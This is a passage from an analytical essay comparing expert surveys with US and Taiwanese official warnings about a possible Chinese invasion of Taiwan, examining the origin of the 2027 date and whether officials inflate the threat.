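Some of the rise in late 2024 may reflect a broader fear of war. In *Welcome to 2035*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2025) report that the share of respondents expecting a direct conflict between Russia and NATO rose from 29 to 45 percent in the same year, and the share expecting someone to use a nuclear weapon rose from 37 to 48 percent. A broader fear of war explains the following year less well, because the share expecting nuclear use fell to 22 percent while the Taiwan figure rose slightly.

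The three CSIS polls can't be used to tell whether more US experts think an invasion likely now than in 2022, because only the 2022 poll asked how likely an invasion was without assuming Beijing had a particular goal. The 2025 question asks for a comparison with a year earlier, but the answers rely on each expert's own sense of how things stood then.

The CSIS polls also draw on a small community. The 2022 poll and the 2024 survey both recruited former officials and prominent scholars, so some people probably answered both. This makes similar results weaker confirmation than they would be from two separate groups. Overlap could help measure changes of opinion, but only if CSIS asked the same people the same question again.

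### Whether the United States would fight

In the 2024 survey, all but two of the 52 American experts were more than slightly confident that the United States would intervene against an invasion. The specialists who answered a Defense Priorities survey about a year later were much more divided. Almost 90 percent thought it unlikely that Washington would stay out completely, but they split fairly evenly into three groups. One expected US troops to defend Taiwan, another expected only weapons and other aid, as in Ukraine, and the third rated both responses as likely. Roughly 60 percent of all the specialists therefore thought it at least somewhat likely that the United States would send troops.

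Some of this difference may reflect a real loss of confidence. The 2024 survey took place under Joe Biden, while Defense Priorities sent out its questions just after Trump's second inauguration. The surveys also asked different people and used different scales, and "moderately confident" is an easier answer to give than "likely".

Defense Priorities also told its respondents to assume that China had not struck US bases at the outset. Kavanagh points out that such a strike would make it hard for Washington to stay out, so the assumption left a president freer to decide whether to intervene. Most respondents thought the assumption realistic. Only about 30 percent expected China to begin an invasion by attacking US bases in Japan, and 20 percent expected an attack on Guam.

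Kavanagh concludes that strategic ambiguity is working, because if American experts can't tell what Washington would do, Beijing can't be certain either. That is plausible, but the survey measured only what Americans think. In 2022, all 64 of CSIS's respondents believed that Beijing already assumed US troops would fight. By December 2025, 68 percent thought Beijing saw Washington as less committed to Taiwan than a year before. That month, 77 percent thought Beijing expected Washington to make some concessions on its Taiwan policy, but only 24 percent thought it expected major ones. These answers don't mean that China now expects the United States to stand aside.

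Two other apparent reversals mostly reflect wording, because the 2024 survey's questions were about what China would be willing to do, while Defense Priorities asked what would happen. Most American respondents in the 2024 survey thought China would be willing to fight intensely for more than a year, but more than half of the Defense Priorities group expected a US–China war over Taiwan to end within a year. Many of the American respondents in the 2024 survey also thought China would be willing to use a nuclear weapon, while 70 percent of the Defense Priorities group thought it unlikely that either side would use even a tactical one.

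### Rankings of risk, and the view from China

Some surveys instead rank Taiwan against other dangers. Every November, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asks foreign policy experts to rate thirty ongoing or possible conflicts by how likely each is to break out or escalate in the coming year and how much it would affect US interests. A crisis in the Taiwan Strait was among the top concerns for 2023, according to CFR's *Great Power Conflict and Development of Nuclear Weapons Are the Top Global Concerns for 2023*. Because the ranking combines likelihood with impact, a crisis can rank near the top even if most experts doubt it will happen.

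The same caution applies to a Chinese ranking. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University surveyed and interviewed dozens of senior experts about the external security risks facing China in 2026. It ranked the Taiwan Strait first and the South China Sea third, whereas more of CSIS's American experts named the South China Sea than the Taiwan Strait as the most likely place for escalation. Both results can be right, because a less likely conflict may still be the greater danger.

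Another difference is that the Tsinghua list treats the Taiwan Strait as a source of danger to China, while US pollsters ask what China will do to Taiwan. A Chinese expert could rank the strait first without expecting Beijing to attack, for instance out of concern about what Taipei or Washington might do.

Experts from Taiwan and Japan are almost absent from the later polls. CSIS and Defense Priorities surveyed only experts in the United States. The Atlantic Council's 2025 survey lists no citizens of Taiwan, Japan or China among its 357 respondents, and its 2026 survey lists two Taiwanese, two Japanese and one Chinese among 447. None of these polls can show whether Taiwanese experts still rate China's abilities lower than American experts do, or whether Taiwanese experts' doubts about US help have grown since 2023.

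## Expert opinion and official warnings compared

US officials have issued warnings about Taiwan since 2021, many of them tied to the year 2027. Only some of these warnings conflict with the expert surveys, because officials have variously made claims about capability (what the PLA can do or will be able to do), intention (what Chinese leaders plan) and what will actually happen. In the surveys, 83 percent of the 2022 CSIS panel saw no Chinese plan for significant force by 2027, and about 85 percent of the Defense Priorities group called an invasion within five years unlikely.

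### Where the 2027 date came from

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 9 March 2021, Senator Dan Sullivan asked Admiral Philip Davidson, the retiring head of US Indo-Pacific Command, how Xi Jinping's recent aggressiveness affected the timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. According to the transcript, Davidson replied that Taiwan was one of China's ambitions and that "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". The six-year period, ending in March 2027, became known as the "Davidson window".

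Davidson didn't specify what the threat was, and people have since read his sentence in different ways. The Taipei Times (2021) took it to mean that China could invade within six years. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) describes it as a belief that China wanted the capability by then. Kavanagh writes that Davidson pointed to an order from Xi to be ready by 2027, but Davidson mentioned no order in that exchange. He also gave no odds of an attack.

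Two weeks later, Admiral John Aquilino, nominated to succeed him, told the same committee that he disagreed with the six-year estimate. He considered the threat more imminent than many people understood, according to AFP's *China threat to Taiwan 'closer than most think'* (2021).

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said that Davidson's remark came from a speech in which Xi had called on the PLA to "develop capabilities to seize Taiwan and move it from 2035 to 2027". US officials had still not released the text three years later, according to Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024). China has a published military goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, but the wording the Pentagon quotes is about faster modernisation and doesn't mention Taiwan. The link between the date and Taiwan therefore rests largely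 on intelligence that outsiders can't check.

### Warnings from 2023 to 2025

The clearest prediction of war came from General Mike Minihan, head of the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command. He wrote in a memo that leaked in early 2023 that "my gut tells me we will fight" China in 2025, and added that he hoped he was wrong. The Pentagon responded by repeating that conflict was "neither imminent nor inevitable", and no war broke out between the two countries in 2025.

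That February, CIA director William Burns gave what became the standard official version. He told a television interviewer that Xi had instructed the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but "that doesn't mean that he's decided to invade in 2027" or in any other year. Xi complained to President Biden in November 2023 about American reports of plans for 2027 or 2035. According to a US official, he said there were no such plans. His denial is weak evidence, since a leader with such plans would probably deny them too.

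Taiwan's government did not identify 2027 as a year in which China might invade until March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). At about the same time, the defence minister said the annual Han Kuang exercises would simulate defending the island against an invasion (Taipei Times, 2025). A military can use a year as a planning assumption in an exercise without thinking an attack likely. Confusion between planning and prediction also arose that November, when President Lai pledged to raise defence spending. An analyst named Shen urged the public not to read Lai's comments as a prediction of an attack in 2027 (Taipei Times, 2025).

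US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, on 31 May 2025 that the threat from China "could be imminent". Kavanagh describes him as saying that an invasion was imminent, but his statement was an alarming warning rather than a forecast.

The most quoted recent warning comes from the Pentagon's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of War, 2025), which says that by the end of 2027 Beijing "expects to be able to fight and win a war on Taiwan". This restates a PLA goal that the report has just described, to be able to achieve "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, likewise treats 2027 as a deadline for developing capability. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the Pentagon report also says that Chinese leaders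 remain unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while countering US forces.

The report's one claim about intention is that Beijing no longer just wants to deter Taiwanese independence, but is applying near-constant pressure to force progress towards unification. Part of its evidence is that major Chinese statements in 2024 and 2025 repeatedly left out the phrase "peaceful unification". The report also notes that a Chinese government office later called peaceful unification the basic policy, so the omission may mean little. This edition, released on 23 December 2025, appears to be the latest.

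### Official statements in 2026

The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment, published on 18 March 2026, says that Beijing has no fixed timeline for unification and no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, as Reuters reported. It calls the PLA's progress on the necessary capabilities "steady but uneven". Introducing the assessment, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said that China was developing the ability to seize Taiwan by force but would probably try to create the conditions for peaceful unification (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

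Commentators disagreed about how new this was. CNN's Yang, in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, presented it as a change of view, and The Washington Times (2026) wrote that it minimised the threat. Kowalewski, in *Washington’s China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, found nothing surprising in it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, wrote that it contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's statement. It is consistent with the statement itself, because Burns had also said that Xi had not decided to invade.

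Later statements have focused on the period after 2027. In July, Senator Tammy Duckworth said that in 2028 China might be more likely to impose an economic blockade than to invade, and could present the blockade as a maritime safety measure, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026). CSIS's definition would make this a quarantine if the coast guard led it. In October, US officials told reporters that an invasion before 2028 was unlikely, citing delays in the PLA's preparations and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They thought China might consider force after the election if Lai's party won again.

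US commanders still use the 2027 date, but with more care. General Ronald Clark, who heads US Army forces in the Pacific, was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare his testimony. In late October he said 2027 remained relevant as a deadline for American readiness but was not a forecast of war, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). Admiral Sam Paparo, the top US commander in the Pacific, said on 5 December that he avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date". He was more concerned about China's growing confidence, according to *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026).

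Taiwanese officials reported more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard vessels around the island soon after the Trump–Xi summit in May, according to The Daily Signal's *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (2026). This is evidence of Chinese activity at the time, but it doesn't establish what China planned to do next.

| Statement | Capability | Intention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
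| Davidson, March 2021 | Possibly implied | Taiwan is an ambition | A "threat" within six years |
| Minihan, early 2023 | – | – | War in 2025 |
| Burns, February 2023 | Xi ordered readiness by 2027 | No decision to invade | – |
| Taiwan's government, March 2025 | – | – | Invasion possible in 2027 |
| Hegseth, May 2025 | – | – | Threat "could be imminent" |
| Pentagon report, December 2025 | China expects to be able to win by the end of 2027 | Force progress towards unification | – |
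| Intelligence agencies, March 2026 | Steady but uneven progress | No current plan to invade in 2027 | – |
| Duckworth, July 2026 | – | – | Blockade likelier than invasion in 2028 |
| US officials, October 2026 | Delays in preparation | Wait for Taiwan's 2028 election | Invasion before 2028 unlikely |
| Paparo, December 2026 | Continuing build-up | – | – |

Clark is not in the table because his deadline is for US forces. Paparo's main point is about how confident Chinese leaders are in their own capability.

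### Where officials and experts disagree

Burns and the 2022 panel can both be right, because Xi could order the PLA to be ready without planning to attack. The 2024 survey is also consistent with what Burns said. Only 13 percent of the American experts and 6 percent of the Taiwanese experts thought the 2027 goal affected Beijing's choice of method, but the others could accept that the order existed and still think politics would decide what China did.

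Minihan disagreed with the experts. He expected a war in 2025, while most of the 2022 panel saw no Chinese plan to use significant force even by 2027. Both views could be right if the war began by accident, but nothing in his memo suggests that he meant only an accidental war.

Experts and officials also differ somewhat on whether an invasion would work. About two-thirds of the specialists in the Defense Priorities survey thought China would probably fail to seize Taiwan if the United States sent troops and nobody used nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's sentence is about what Beijing expects, so both could be true if Beijing is overconfident. But the intelligence agencies say Chinese officials recognise that an invasion would "carry a high risk of failure", which suggests Beijing is not overconfident. Paparo's remark about growing confidence is more worrying, although that confidence could still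 be low. The official statements differ from one another on this question about as much as they differ from the experts' views.

Experts and officials may also disagree about the years after 2027. The Defense Priorities question covered the period to early 2030. The US officials quoted in October 2026 called an invasion unlikely until 2028 and saw more danger after Taiwan's election. They gave no odds for that period, so it is unclear whether they share the experts' view of it.

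Officials and experts broadly agree that China will keep pressuring Taiwan but may not invade. The Pentagon describes a campaign to force progress towards unification. Similarly, 79 percent of the 2022 panel expected Xi to prioritise progress towards peaceful unification, which CSIS said at the time would probably involve more coercion.

### Do commanders inflate the threat?

Kavanagh attributes the gap between officials and experts partly to their incentives. Commanders need money from Congress and want their forces to prepare urgently, so they gain from making an attack seem close. Scholars have less to gain, she argues, and may know more about long-term trends and Chinese politics. The Stimson Center (2025) goes further, claiming that many politicians and defence leaders treat an invasion as inevitable mainly because they need a threat to justify their budgets. Beijing made a similar accusation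 the day after Davidson testified.

The transcript of Davidson's hearing gives the argument some support. Shortly before asking about the timeline, Sullivan asked whether Davidson needed the full $4.6 billion for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a programme to strengthen US forces in the region, and Davidson said he did. A Republican congressional aide later told Defense News that "you can draw a direct line" from his comments to military financing for Taiwan. This shows that the warning helped to raise money, but not that Davidson exaggerated to raise it. He was about to retire, and he gave the six-year figure in answer to Sullivan's question about a timeline.

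The overall spending figures are less useful as evidence. Kavanagh estimates that military rivalry with China cost about $260 billion a year between 2012 and 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How One Man’s Prediction Fueled Fears of a 2027 Taiwan Invasion* (2026). That period began nine years before Davidson spoke, so the average can't show how much his warning added to spending.

Her comparison also makes the gap between experts and officials look larger than it is. She contrasts the experts' low estimates of the chance of an invasion with statements by Davidson, Minihan and Hegseth, but only Minihan clearly predicted a war. If the survey had asked whether Xi wanted the PLA to be ready by 2027, many of the same experts might have said yes.

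One argument for trusting the officials is that they see classified material. Davidson had testified in a closed session that same morning, and Burns described Xi's order as something the CIA knew from intelligence. Their access is a good reason to take them seriously about the order, but a weaker reason to trust a forecast of war, because Xi may not have decided yet. The intelligence agencies also see classified material, and in 2026 they reported no current plan for an invasion in 2027.

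Commanders also have a duty to prepare for attacks that will probably never happen. Paparo said that his forces must be ready every day. Kavanagh partly agrees, writing that an unlikely event deserves significant attention if its consequences would be extremely severe. Shen adds that a specific year is useful for planning, such as scheduling Taiwan's purchases of fighter jets and tanks. But the public may mistake a planning date for a forecast, as people in Washington did when they called the Pentagon to ask whether China would invade in 2027.

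A warning may also help to prevent the attack it describes. If Davidson's testimony led to more US forces in the Pacific, and those forces made an invasion less attractive, then a peaceful 2027 would not prove him wrong. This argument is hard to test, because its supporters could count either war or peace in their favour. The evidence so far is mixed. The March 2026 assessment lists possible US intervention among the factors Beijing would weigh, according to the Taipei Times (2026). But in October, officials mainly cited the PLA's delays and Taiwanese politics as reasons to expect no invasion before 2028.

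Think tanks also have leanings. Defense Priorities favours fewer US military commitments abroad, and in Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, Kavanagh considers how the United States could avoid fighting over Taiwan. A low estimate of the threat supports that position, much as a high estimate supports a commander's request for money. Kavanagh's leanings matter more for her interpretation than for the 85 percent figure, since respondents chose from a plain four-point scale.

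Incentives can also push officials towards reassurance. President Trump has played down the risk of an attack and says that Xi promised not to attack while Trump is in office, which Beijing has never confirmed. Intelligence officials serving under Trump might therefore feel pressure to publish a reassuring assessment. There is no direct evidence that this happened in March 2026, and Kowalewski's view that the findings were unsurprising counts against it.

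### Respondents who became officials

Kavanagh's explanation treats officials and experts as separate groups, but people move between them. Respondents to the 2022 CSIS survey included Scott Swift, a retired US admiral, Chad Sbragia, a former head of the Pentagon's China policy, and Elbridge Colby, who also took part in the 2024 survey. Colby became under secretary of defense for policy in April 2025, eight months before the Pentagon released its report on China. Kavanagh herself was a respondent in 2024.

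CSIS doesn't publish individual answers, so outsiders can't check whether Colby's public statements changed when he took office. In the 2022 results, none of the 28 former senior officials rated an invasion as likely. Officials may feel freer to give low estimates once they have left government, as Kavanagh's argument would suggest, but it is equally possible that most senior officials never thought an invasion likely.

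### Does the 2026 assessment vindicate the experts?

The intelligence agencies' finding that China has no current plan to invade in 2027 matches what most of the 2022 panel believed. But it is another judgement about Beijing's intentions, and 2027 has not yet begun. The finding also describes China's plans as of March 2026, and China could have had a plan in 2022 and dropped it later, perhaps because of the purges in the PLA. It is also narrower than the panel's view, because it covers only an invasion, while CSIS asked about any significant military force, which could include a violent blockade.

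The assessment fits the view of the 42 percent of experts surveyed in 2022 who thought Beijing would wait indefinitely. But if Beijing has no fixed timeline, the 44 percent who thought it had a hard deadline of 2049 were wrong.

The assessment only partly supports the 2024 survey. The agencies describe an invasion as extremely challenging, which is consistent with the view of most experts in both groups that China could not yet carry one out. But the agencies also expect Beijing to consider the PLA's readiness when deciding "whether and how" to use force. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which most respondents said the 2027 modernisation goal would not affect how China acted. However, the survey question assumed that Taiwan had crossed a red line, an assumption the assessment does not make.

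Agreement between the agencies and the experts is also weaker confirmation than it may seem, because most of the 2022 panel were former government staff, who may have learned to interpret China's behavior in the same way as the assessment's writers. In December 2025, before the assessment appeared, more respondents to the CSIS poll thought the risk of a US–China war over Taiwan had risen over the past year than thought it had fallen, so experts as a whole had not become more relaxed.
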